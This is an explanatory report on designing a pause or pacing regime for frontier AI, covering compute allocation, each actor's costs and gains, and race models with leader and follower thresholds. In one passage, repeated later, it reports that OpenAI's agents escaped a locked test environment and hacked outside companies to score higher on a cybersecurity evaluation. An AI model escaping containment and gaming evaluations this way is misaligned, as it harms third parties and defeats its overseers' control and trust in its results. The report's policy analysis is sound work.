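# Designing a pause on frontier AI development: graded incentives for companies and governments

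## What a pause on frontier AI would stop, and whose agreement it needs

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, including those a company runs only for its own staff. A pause would temporarily stop work on making them more capable, but people could keep using existing models. Campaigners asked for a six-month pause in 2023, and in July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the US government to help build the means to slow development. Neither request is binding. A pause holds only if the companies and governments that could break it have reasons to keep it. These reasons differ between a leading company, a rival a few months behind, and a government that fears another country will develop stronger models first.

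### How companies build and use a frontier model

*When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, divides AI development into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the hardware and oversee the training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and pick the next idea to try. All of this work uses compute, meaning chips, data centers and electricity. The training run that produces the finished model comes at the end, after a long period of experiments and data generation. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, the research group Epoch AI found that this last run took only a small part of what OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai each spent on research compute.

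A rule that banned only big training runs would miss most of what a company does to improve its models. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, also warns that better algorithms would pile up unused and that capability could jump once training resumed.

Companies must divide the same chips among capability research, safety research and inference, which means running the finished model, for example to answer customers' questions. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic devotes a larger share to research. Its filing for a stock market listing put its compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion, and Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that less than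 a third of this went on serving customers. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

Whether extra safety research slows AI development depends on where its compute comes from. In the model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), safety research delays new capabilities if it takes compute from capability research, but not if it takes compute used to serve customers.

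AI systems now do part of AI research. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic also tests each new model by asking it to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. The average speedup rose from about 3x in May 2025 to about 52x in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. People still choose most of the goals. If AI systems did that too, they would be producing their own more capable successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

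A pause is harder to draft than it was in 2023 because using an existing model can now also be a way of developing the next one. A company may use the same chips to have Claude answer customers' questions and to have ten thousand copies of Claude redesign its training code.

### Pause, pacing, ban and conditional pause

People who want to slow AI development ask for different things. The standard example of a proposed pause is the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which called on all AI labs to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model.

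Pacing slows the growth of capability without stopping it. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) describe a hypothetical company that puts 64% of its compute into capability research and 19% into serving customers. Under pacing, it puts 19% into capability research and 51% into serving customers. They roughly estimate that capping the capability share at 15% from January 2027 would delay runaway self-improvement by a year, though they say they are not very confident in any given detail. Pacing becomes a pause when the cap falls to zero, and AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* accordingly treats a rule that all compute must serve outside customers as a pause.

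A permanent ban would have no end date and no test for lifting it. An example would be a law that forbade anyone ever to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has 134,015 signatories, comes close. It calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and strong public support for it, which makes the ban open-ended rather than permanent. A company deciding whether to accept it might see little difference, since nobody can say when scientists will reach that consensus.

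A conditional pause starts only when a test result triggers it. For example, a company whose new model scores above an agreed level on a test of automated AI research would have to stop larger training runs until outside auditors confirm its safeguards. As Lifland notes, a conditional rule can bind one company and not another, or the same company one week and not the next. Fist and Khan, of the think tank Institute for Progress, argue that concrete thresholds could let people with different forecasts agree on a rule. Someone who expects AI progress to stall soon gives up little by accepting a limit that applies only if progress continues.

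Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, is more favorable to pacing AI development than to pausing it. He thinks it would be a blunder to halt progress and then resume it from a worse position, but he also complains that no one knows what "pacing" means in practice.

### From the 2023 letter to "Pacing the Frontier"

On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published its open letter, which by its count has 31,810 signatures. The signatories wanted a public and verifiable pause that included all key actors, and a government moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the institute was not asking for an end to AI research or for the withdrawal of products already on the market. The institute's staff also guessed that the labs would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to keep going.

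The labs did not pause, and six months later Max Tegmark, who had organized the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that tech executives were locked in a "race to the bottom". Others thought the request was premature. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), still holds that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers.

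By the summer of 2026, AI companies were raising the idea of a pause. On 4 June Anthropic wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", as quoted in Scientific American. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the company to pause its model training.

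*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement by employees of frontier AI companies, appeared a week after that disclosure. They ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed". The tools are meant "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The employees are asking for the means to slow development, but not yet for a slowdown. The statement had 1,134 signatories when Stan (2026) reported it on 28 July in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and later reached 1,386. Signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic both officially endorsed the statement.

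These people gave up little by signing, and no company promised to do anything. But the statement records that many people in the industry want an option they cannot create alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms".

### Why one developer hesitates to stop alone

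The signatories describe each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". The table below illustrates this pressure for two equally placed developers, A and B, each of which can pause or race. The numbers are invented and represent how well each developer does overall, counting revenue, standing and safety together.

| | B pauses | B races |
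|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If company B pauses, company A gets a payoff of 3 by pausing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by racing. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, although each would have gotten 3 if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The same reasoning applies to two countries.

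A pause can hold only if it meets two conditions, both of which the table shows. The first is the participation condition, which requires that an actor expect to be better off inside the arrangement than outside it. If A joins and B pauses too, A gets 3. If B will pause only when A does, staying out leads to the race and A gets 1, so A joins. If B has promised to pause regardless, A gets 4 by staying out and has no reason to sign. A pause that takes effect only once every necessary party has signed therefore attracts members more easily than one that starts with volunteers.

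The other is the compliance condition, which requires that an actor already in the pause expect to lose more than it gains by cheating. If A races in secret while B pauses, A gets 4 instead of 3, a gain of 1. If inspectors catch half of all cheats and A keeps its gain even when caught, the penalty must exceed 2 to deter A. If they catch only one cheat in ten, it must exceed 10. Weak monitoring can make the necessary penalty so large that nobody believes it would be imposed.

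How closely this table matches the real situation is open to dispute. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute in effect rejected the 4, the payoff for continuing while the other developer pauses, on the grounds that nobody "wins" by building a system that might be uncontrollable. If the 4 is lowered to a 2, each developer prefers to pause as long as the other does. They then need proof that the other has really stopped, and penalties matter much less. The 0, the payoff for pausing alone, is also doubtful for some players. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. And OpenAI did pause some training by itself after its agents escaped, so fear of one's own models can outweigh fear of rivals, at least for a while. Formal race models replace the invented payoffs with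 probabilities of winning and of disaster.

Real developers are not equally placed either. Suppose B is a follower, a company behind the leader that could still catch up, and a pause would freeze it in third place. B now gets 1 from a joint pause and 2 from a race, so it no longer wants the deal. A still does, because it gets 3 from a pause and 1 from a race. The deal therefore lacks B's buy-in, its willingness to join an arrangement and keep to it.

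The designer could reduce the rule's strictness, meaning how far it cuts capability progress for those it binds. B might sign a loose enough rule, but A would also move faster, which would defeat part of the pause's purpose. Alternatively, the designer could keep A's limit where it is and offer B something worth more than 1, such as cheap compute for serving customers or a somewhat lighter limit. Graded incentives are duties, rewards and penalties that differ in this way by type of actor, so that each has sufficient reason to comply. But if B's lighter limit lets it close the gap with A, A's 3 starts to shrink, and A may withdraw.

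### Whose agreement a pause needs

A pause would stop the work of the leading AI companies, so it needs their agreement first. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used computing capacity equal to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. Meta's AI lab had about 1 million and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI 0.6 million. Chip counts are only a rough guide to who has the best models, but they show which companies could catch up if the leaders paused, and a leader will not pause for long while trailing companies continue.

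Small developers matter more for the models they can build on than for what they can train today. Many start from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and which no one can recall after release. Their interests already differ from those of some frontier companies. In July 2026 Anthropic was not among the signatories of an open letter about open-weight models, as the software developer Simon Willison pointed out. Three days later it called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

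Chip and cloud suppliers could make a pause much easier to enforce. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their hardware from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, so these suppliers could notice forbidden work and shut it down. But the suppliers could also rent capacity to other developers. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. A pause that bound only those five would leave plenty of room for leakage, the movement of restricted development to actors or places the rule does not cover. SpaceX is a further complication because it competes with Anthropic and Google while renting computing capacity to both.

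Employees carry out the research and would probably be the first to know about a secret restart. Investors decide whether a company that has stopped improving its models can still raise money. Fortune (2026) observed that Anthropic was valued at almost $1 trillion and preparing to go public when it raised the idea of an industry-wide pause. Axios put the share of the US stock market tied to hopes for AI at roughly 40%.

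Only governments can compel a company that refuses to join, or permit competitors to coordinate where competition law might forbid it. The US government has some public support for acting. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an AP-NORC poll of October 2026 in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast. But a US law would not bind developers in China, and American companies and officials fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead. The participation condition for the US and Chinese governments is the same as for A and B, and no higher authority can punish a breach.

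## Listing what each actor would gain and lose

The designer of a pause can list four things for each of these actors: what it would lose in a pause, what it would gain, what it could do if it stayed out, and how much its refusal would harm the pause. The losses, gains and alternatives together show how much the actor would want in return for joining, and the harm from its refusal shows whether its agreement is worth that much.

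The designer has to settle the terms of the pause before listing gains and losses, because six months without large training runs and an open-ended cap on research compute would cause different losses. Staying out also becomes more attractive if the terms commit the other actors to stop anyway. Each company needs more than one row in the list, since its founders, staff and shareholders may want different things.

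### Income a pause can spare, and value it cannot

Customers can keep using existing models during a pause, so AI companies keep the income from them, at least at first. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI took in $10 billion and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). The adjusted loss leaves out $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to the Chinese financial news report *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (金融界, 2026).

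These figures imply adjusted costs of about $20.9 billion, so OpenAI would have to cut costs by just over half to break even. Research used about half of its compute in 2025, so a pause on capability research could improve its finances for a while by closing much of the gap, provided OpenAI could get out of its chip contracts or use the chips to serve paying customers.

Anthropic has less need than OpenAI to save on research. It took in $16.96 billion in the same quarter and had an operating loss of only $567 million, though it counts sales through cloud partners more fully than OpenAI does. But *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's stock market filing, puts its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion and its cash at $131 billion. The commitments equal nearly twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so Anthropic is counting on a lot of growth.

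Some of that growth could come from existing models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* that Amodei told a conference in September that even if AI development froze, companies would be using "maybe only 5% or 10%" of the technology's possible value. If he is right, customers could get ten to twenty times as much value from the models they already have, and AI companies could charge for part of it. But his figure was a rough guess, and he was arguing for a slowdown.

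In November OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and Anthropic was aiming for $1.4 trillion in its share offering, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). These valuations are about 25 and 21 times the companies' annualized revenue, so they make sense for investors only if revenue grows several times over.

A pause could cost Anthropic's shareholders a lot of money even if the company kept every customer. Anthropic listed on 19 November at $83 a share and raised a record $81.3 billion. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the price reached $114.99 on the first day, valuing the company at more than $2 trillion, then fell to about $95. That drop erased over $300 billion in market value, while Anthropic's revenue for the first half of the year was $16.3 billion.

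The income a company would keep during a pause also depends on its rivals. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, which Mowshowitz attributes partly to a period when its models compared poorly with competitors'. A company that paused alone could expect a similar period whenever a rival released a better model. In a joint pause, the leaders would keep their relative positions, but followers could catch up and push prices down. The longer a pause lasted, the less of their current income the paused companies would keep.

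### How beliefs about danger change the ledger

The main gain from a pause is a lower chance of disaster. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

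A shareholder who cares only about money might see a 10% chance of a catastrophe that would make the shares worthless. If a joint pause halved that chance, the shareholder should accept it as long as it took no more than about 5% off the company's value, or around $74 billion for a company worth $1.4 trillion. A shareholder who puts the chance at zero should give up nothing for safety. People who agree on a company's accounts can therefore still disagree about whether a pause is in its interest, because they estimate the risk differently.

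This calculation understates the case for a pause, because most of the people a disaster would harm own no shares. It also applies only to a joint pause, because a company that stops while its rivals continue bears the full cost but reduces the danger much less.

### Where company leaders stood in autumn 2026

In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Within days, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI all said that AI development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

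Amodei had the most detailed plan. He wants frontier companies to host embedded evaluators, outside assessors with ongoing access like that of employees, including offices, badges and company laptops. He also wants the companies to agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from democratic governments, and he hopes for agreements with authoritarian states later. He thinks slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators without waiting for others to act, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

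Altman accepts that slowing down has drawbacks but said, "Pacing will be well worth this cost" (ABC News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026). He also said that pacing does not mean stopping, and Amodei has said he does not favor an all-out halt. A designer should therefore record both as supporters of pacing. Whether they would accept a full pause, and on what terms, is still unknown.

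Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejected a coordinated slowdown. According to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), he argued that each company already has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, and that it faces "significant liability" if they cause harm. He also expects customers to avoid AI agents that do not do what they ask. This argument is weakest for models that have no customers yet. The OpenAI agents behind July's hacks were still in testing, so customers could not have punished OpenAI beforehand by switching to another product.

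Zuckerberg opposes an industrywide slowdown but said companies could pause over their own safety concerns, according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026). That leaves room for a conditional pause, although he might still object to outsiders running the tests.

He also said that Meta commits the "significant majority" of its compute to serving people, compared with less than a third at Anthropic. If both figures are right, a cap on the share of compute that goes to capability research would hurt Anthropic, which supports a slowdown, more than Meta, which opposes one. The comparison is loose, because Meta also runs social networks and the figures depend on which chips one counts. But someone designing a pause could ask Meta to let an auditor check its figure, and then ask what it would lose under such a cap.

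Meta's strongest reason to stay out of a pause is that it is behind. If the leaders stopped and Meta did not, it would have enough computing capacity to catch up, so its refusal could end the pause for everyone. SpaceXAI is also behind, yet Musk supports slowing down. His gains and losses are hard to weigh because SpaceX, which raised $75 billion in a share offering in June, also earns money by renting chips to rivals.

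### Nvidia, small developers and the White House

Nvidia sells the chips on which most of this work runs, and investors valued it at more than $5 trillion in September (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that companies should pause if they notice that a product is unsafe, but should otherwise "run as fast as they can". In August he said that AI companies should pace themselves if they felt out of control, but by mid-September he was putting the risk that AI ends the world by 2030 at zero (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*).

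A pause would cost Nvidia some sales of chips for research, though its total loss would depend on whether customers bought chips to serve users instead. Doubts about demand can also hurt its share price, which fell in seven out of eight trading sessions in October as investors worried that AI spending might not last, according to The Straits Times' *'All of this is going to pass'* (2026). A pacing rule that moves compute from research to serving users would threaten Nvidia much less than a rule that leaves data centers idle. If Nvidia refused to cooperate, it could seriously weaken the pause by selling chips to developers outside the arrangement.

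No single executive speaks for small and open-weight developers, so a designer has to infer most of their gains and losses from their circumstances. A pause that binds only frontier models would do them little direct harm, though they would lose the next round of free models to build on. They would benefit because the gap between them and the frontier would stop growing. They also have reason to suspect that the leading companies would write the rules to suit themselves. In July, for example, Anthropic called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which could take away a cheap way for these developers to improve their models.

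Small developers that stayed out of the pause would keep working with the models they have already downloaded. One small company's refusal does almost no harm in the first months, but it matters more later, as better algorithms let smaller training runs approach the capabilities of the paused frontier models. Loosening the leaders' limits at the start to win over small developers therefore makes little sense, but the row for small developers needs regular updating.

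The White House may be the most important holdout, because companies cannot force a rival to slow down. AP's reporters list Trump's pushback among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown, and say his administration does not want to lose the country's edge over China. Companies can still do some things without the government, and Altman said OpenAI does not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before acting on safety.

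Companies also have to weigh the risk of displeasing the administration. In February Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. That dispute was about military use, not a pause, but Anthropic warned in its filing that it could drive customers away. Any company thinking of defying the White House over a slowdown will have noticed that risk.

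### What investors could block

Investors differ in their power to stop a company from pausing. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company chooses a majority of the board. Outside shareholders therefore cannot easily vote down a pause, but they can still sell their shares. Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google about 14%, as Dina (2026) reported in *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'*. At a valuation of $1.4 trillion, each stake is worth around $200 billion.

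OpenAI depends on investors more immediately. The first part of its new funding round brought in $11 billion, about as much as its adjusted operating loss in a single quarter. Investors who disliked a pause could resist it without votes by declining to put in more money. OpenAI could accept a pause more easily if it had already raised enough to get through it, or if the terms let it cut research spending.

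### The employee problem

A company that pauses may lose the very people whose work it has stopped. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, an online essay from the earlier debate about conditional pauses, explains how. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match humans at most mental work.)

A pause would most affect the researchers who make frontier models more capable. They tend to have high status and long records at the company, so they can rally their colleagues against the decision. They also know which methods worked, and if they move to a rival that has not paused, this knowledge speeds up the rival's work. A company that foresees this has a strong incentive never to pause.

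Pay in shares makes the problem worse. If a pause cut the share price by 30%, a researcher with a $500,000 salary and $4 million in shares (both invented figures) would lose $1.2 million, more than two years' salary. A rival that is still developing can offer new shares with better prospects. In practice, OpenAI's share pay runs at more than $10 billion a year. Anthropic's staff could sell only 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, so most of their holdings still depended on the price.

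The essay and its commenters suggest several remedies. For example, a company could warn staff when it thinks a pause is likely within a year, and even run an internal prediction market on the question. This was easier when the companies were private. At a listed company, news of a coming pause would move the share price, so managers would have to publish it or stop informed employees from trading.

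Each employee could also have a "pause role", a safety project to join if capability work stopped. The commenters disagree about how hard this switch would be. One doubts that a large company can change direction within days or weeks. Another replies that software companies reorganize all the time, and that the people who run servers or clean data could keep doing much the same work. A third thinks the switch works only if safety is already a large part of the company's work. Anthropic's safety work, at about 6% of research compute, would have to grow a lot to meet that condition. Some safety research also makes models more capable, so the new projects would need to be checked for this.

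Paid leave keeps employees from joining rivals but gives them no work to do, and the essay considers several years of it. A commenter calls this self-defeating because a paused company would spend its savings on idle staff while newcomers learned the same skills elsewhere and AI systems took over more of the research. This objection is stronger now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code. Leave may still keep employees from competitors for the first few months, when their knowledge of unpublished methods is most valuable.

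The essay's readers also propose paying staff mainly in cash and buying back the shares they already hold. Cash pay removes much of the personal loss, but it is expensive for a company like OpenAI that already loses money. If the company buys back shares before it announces the pause, other shareholders overpay for stock that is about to fall. If it buys them afterwards, at the lower price, employees have already taken the loss.

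None of this forces anyone to stay, and California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce most non-compete clauses. A joint pause does more to keep researchers than any pay scheme, because it leaves fewer places where they could do the same work. Some staff may not resent a pause. More than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and Coxon's resignation shows that a company can also lose people by going too fast. An anonymous survey could ask capability researchers what they would do in a pause and what would keep them. It would be cheap and would improve this row a great deal.

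### Telling support from willingness to pay

Public statements are weak evidence of what a company would give up. Musk signed the Future of Life Institute's letter in 2023 and announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later. Mowshowitz finds a similar tension in Anthropic's filing. He reads it to mean that the company will not slow down unless the whole industry does, and that its core business plan is recursive self-improvement, the process Amodei wants a speed limit on.

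A developer that sincerely prefers a joint pause may still race while its rivals do, so this need not be hypocrisy. Refusing to pause unless others do therefore doesn't show whether a developer sincerely supports a pause or only wants the good publicity. An investor prospectus is also not a neutral record of what a company would do. Mowshowitz himself thinks Anthropic understates in its prospectus how much it would give up for safety, in order to look like a normal company.

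Actions that require a company to give something up are better evidence. Hosting embedded evaluators means giving up some secrecy, but it does not by itself slow research. Meta delayed the release of its Muse agent for several months over safety and security, a sacrifice it made alone, but it may have kept developing stronger models in the meantime. OpenAI said it was putting off its share offering while it continued its safety work, though it may have had other reasons to wait, given its losses. OpenAI's decisions to halt some of its own training are stronger evidence because they stopped the activity that a pause would restrict.

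The best test of whether a company wants a pause would be asking it to sign a commitment that takes effect automatically once named rivals sign the same text. A company that wants only a reputation for supporting a pause would hesitate, because its rivals might sign. A company that expects to keep a pause would also prepare for one by negotiating chip contracts that let it cut back, paying its researchers more in cash, and letting auditors publish how it divides its compute. A company counts as an opponent if it praises pacing but lobbies privately for exemptions or hires researchers from a rival that has stopped.

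The table is a first list of what each actor would gain and lose from a joint pause of several months. Except for the public positions, the entries are judgments that a designer should revise as companies reveal more.

| Actor | Position in autumn 2026 | Main cost | Main gain | Option outside | Harm if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | For pacing alongside rivals | Growth behind their share prices; chips already ordered | Less danger; lower research bills | Keep racing | Very high |
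| Meta | Against coordination | Chance to catch up | Leaders stop pulling away | Overtake paused leaders | High |
| SpaceXAI | Musk for slowing | Chance to catch up; perhaps rental income | Less danger; leaders stop pulling away | Overtake paused leaders | High |
| Small and open-weight developers | No single position | Better models to build on | Smaller gap to the frontier | Build on released models | Low at first, then rising |
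| Nvidia | Against | Chip sales for research | Little, if Huang is right about the risk | Sell to developers outside | High |
| Investors | Divided over AI's prospects | Value resting on future models | Lower risk of an uninsurable disaster | Sell, or fund a rival | High for OpenAI, lower for Anthropic |
| Research staff | Many for pacing | Share value; interesting work | Less danger | Join a rival | High if rivals continue |
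| US government | White House resists | Possible loss of lead over China | Less danger to the public | Let companies race | Very high |

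## Calculating when leaders and followers would accept a pause

The table of gains and losses doesn't show how large an inducement each actor needs to accept a pause. To estimate that, a designer has to put the value of winning the race and the harm from a disaster on one scale, then work out how racing changes the chance of each. Several game-theory models do this. Their numbers are only rough, but their formulas show how much larger the inducement must be for a follower than for a leader.

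Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the first formal model of this kind, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. In the model, each developer chooses once how much safety to give up for speed. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), the model showed that competition leads developers to skimp on safety, and that knowing too much about a rival's progress makes this worse. But the model excluded disasters whose harm is greater than the value of winning, and many people who want a pause think the harm would be far greater. Roussel and colleagues remove that limit.

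### The leader's threshold and the follower's

In their model, two states each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. The table defines the symbols and gives invented values for an example. (B is a number here, not the company B of the earlier example.)

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| s | Chance that a state avoids disaster if it races and wins; a state that pauses has s = 1 | 0.9 |
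| W | Winner's advantage, from 0 (losing safely is as good as winning) to 1 (winner takes all) | 1 |
| C | Cost of losing control of superintelligence, where a safe win is worth 1 | To be found |
| Δ | The leader's lead in capability | 0.04 |
| σ | Uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence | 0.1 |
| B | Speed advantage from racing, equal to (1 − s)/σ | 1 |
| L | A state's chance of losing if both pause; for the leader it is 1/(1 + e^(Δ/σ)) | Leader 0.4, follower 0.6 |

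A state that wins safely gets 1, and a state that loses safely gets 1 − W. In a disaster both get −C.

Suppose the rival pauses. If a state races anyway, its chance of winning rises from p, which is 1 − L, to some higher number q. The extra chance of winning is worth W(q − p). But racing also causes a disaster with probability q(1 − s), and each disaster costs 1 + C, because the state loses its win and suffers C as well. Pausing is therefore at least as good as racing when

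q(1 − s)(1 + C) ≥ W(q − p).

Roussel and colleagues assume that q = p/(p + L × e^(−B)), so (q − p)/q equals L(1 − e^(−B)). Dividing both sides by q(1 − s) then gives the threshold:

C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1.

The leader and the follower use the same formula, each with its own value of L. In the example, the leader's threshold is 10 × 0.632 × 0.4 − 1, or about 1.5, and the follower's is 10 × 0.632 × 0.6 − 1, or about 2.8. Losing the race is worth zero, so the follower pauses only if a disaster is at least 2.8 times as bad as victory is good.

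The follower must fear disaster more than the leader does to accept a pause, for two reasons. Racing alone raises the follower's chance of winning from 40% to 64%, while it raises the leader's only from 60% to 80%. The follower is also less likely to cause a disaster, at about 6.4% compared with the leader's 8%, because in this model a reckless state does harm only if it wins.

If the rival races, a state needs a stronger reason to pause:

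C ≥ sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × L − 1.

This comes to about 5.2 for the leader and 8.3 for the follower. Putting the four thresholds together:

| Cost of disaster, C | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 2.8 | Both race |
| 2.8 to 5.2 | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 5.2 | Both pause |

Between 1.5 and 2.8, the leader would pause if the follower did, but the follower races, so the leader does too. Between 2.8 and 5.2, a pause is stable once it exists, but the two sides have to reach it first, which depends more on diplomacy and inspection than on payments. Above 5.2, the leader pauses whatever the follower does, and the follower then prefers to pause as well.

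When the leader is further ahead, with an 80% chance of winning, it pauses whatever the follower does once C exceeds 2.1, but the follower keeps racing until C reaches 4.1. With C at 3, the leader stops and the follower tries to overtake it, a case Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". A designer who has persuaded a confident leader to stop may therefore still face the harder task of persuading the follower.

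In the paper, the researchers set s at 0.85, based on surveys of AI experts. With that value, W at 1 and two evenly matched states, doubling σ from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts the threshold from 1.6 to 0.8 if the rival pauses, and from 8.9 to 2.2 if the rival races. The threshold falls because speed is worth less when it is less certain what it takes to win.

These thresholds are compliance conditions, which determine when a state would rather keep a pause than cheat on it. The participation condition, that a state prefers both pausing to both racing, is easy to meet in this model. If both pause, a state expects 1 − LW. If both race, it expects s(1 − LW) − (1 − s)C, which is always less. Both states would therefore sign a pause that takes effect only when both have signed, even if C were zero.

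That result depends on a generous definition of a pause. When both states "pause" in this model, one of them still builds superintelligence safely and wins, and the follower still has a 40% chance of being the winner. A real pause might freeze the follower in second place for years. The designer would have to subtract that loss from the follower's gain from signing, and the loss could easily exceed the gain.

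### How inducements move the thresholds

A payment for pausing adds to the left side of the first inequality. If the payment is t, measured as a share of the value of a safe win, the threshold falls by t/(q(1 − s)). A fine for racing lowers the threshold in the same way, but the fine must first be multiplied by the chance of catching the cheat. The table applies this to the example.

| Change | Leader's threshold | Follower's threshold |
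|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| The follower receives 0.05 for pausing | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Any cheat pays a fine of 0.1, and inspectors catch half of them | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| Winner's advantage W falls from 1 to 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Speed advantage B falls from 1 to 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

A payment of about 0.08 would lower the follower's threshold to the leader's. This is a large payment, since it equals 8% of the value of winning the race to superintelligence.

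Reducing W or B makes both the leader and the follower more willing to accept a pause. W would fall if the winner had to share its technology with the loser on terms the loser trusted. In the model, B depends only on s and σ, but a designer could presumably lower it in other ways, such as by limiting chips to slow secret development.

If C is 2, the leader could afford to fund the payment itself. The follower needs about 0.05 to stay honest, and the leader gains 0.26 by replacing a mutual race with a mutual pause. But complying is only about 0.04 better for the leader than cheating, so it would break the deal if doing so saved it the 0.05. The leader should therefore give the money at the start to a third party, who pays the follower for as long as it complies.

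### Two firms that care only about profit

A state may fear a catastrophe because it would harm its citizens. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask whether two firms that care only about profit would ever slow down without a government forcing them to.

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed of development between zero and full speed. Safety research advances at a steady rate g, a fraction of full development speed. Disaster cannot happen while the stronger firm's capability is at or below the level that safety research can handle. Above that safety threshold, disaster can happen at any time, and the risk never falls as the gap between capability and the threshold grows. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

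In one stable pattern, both firms race forever. In the other, which the economists call pacing, the follower always develops at full speed. The leader races to a chosen distance above the safety threshold, then waits until safety research or its rival catches up. Once both firms are at the safety threshold, they advance together at rate g.

The leader picks the distance that gives it the most profit. This can be zero, meaning it starts waiting immediately, or infinite, meaning it never waits. If safety research is far behind, the leader keeps racing, because during a long wait it would lose growth while its existing models stayed dangerous.

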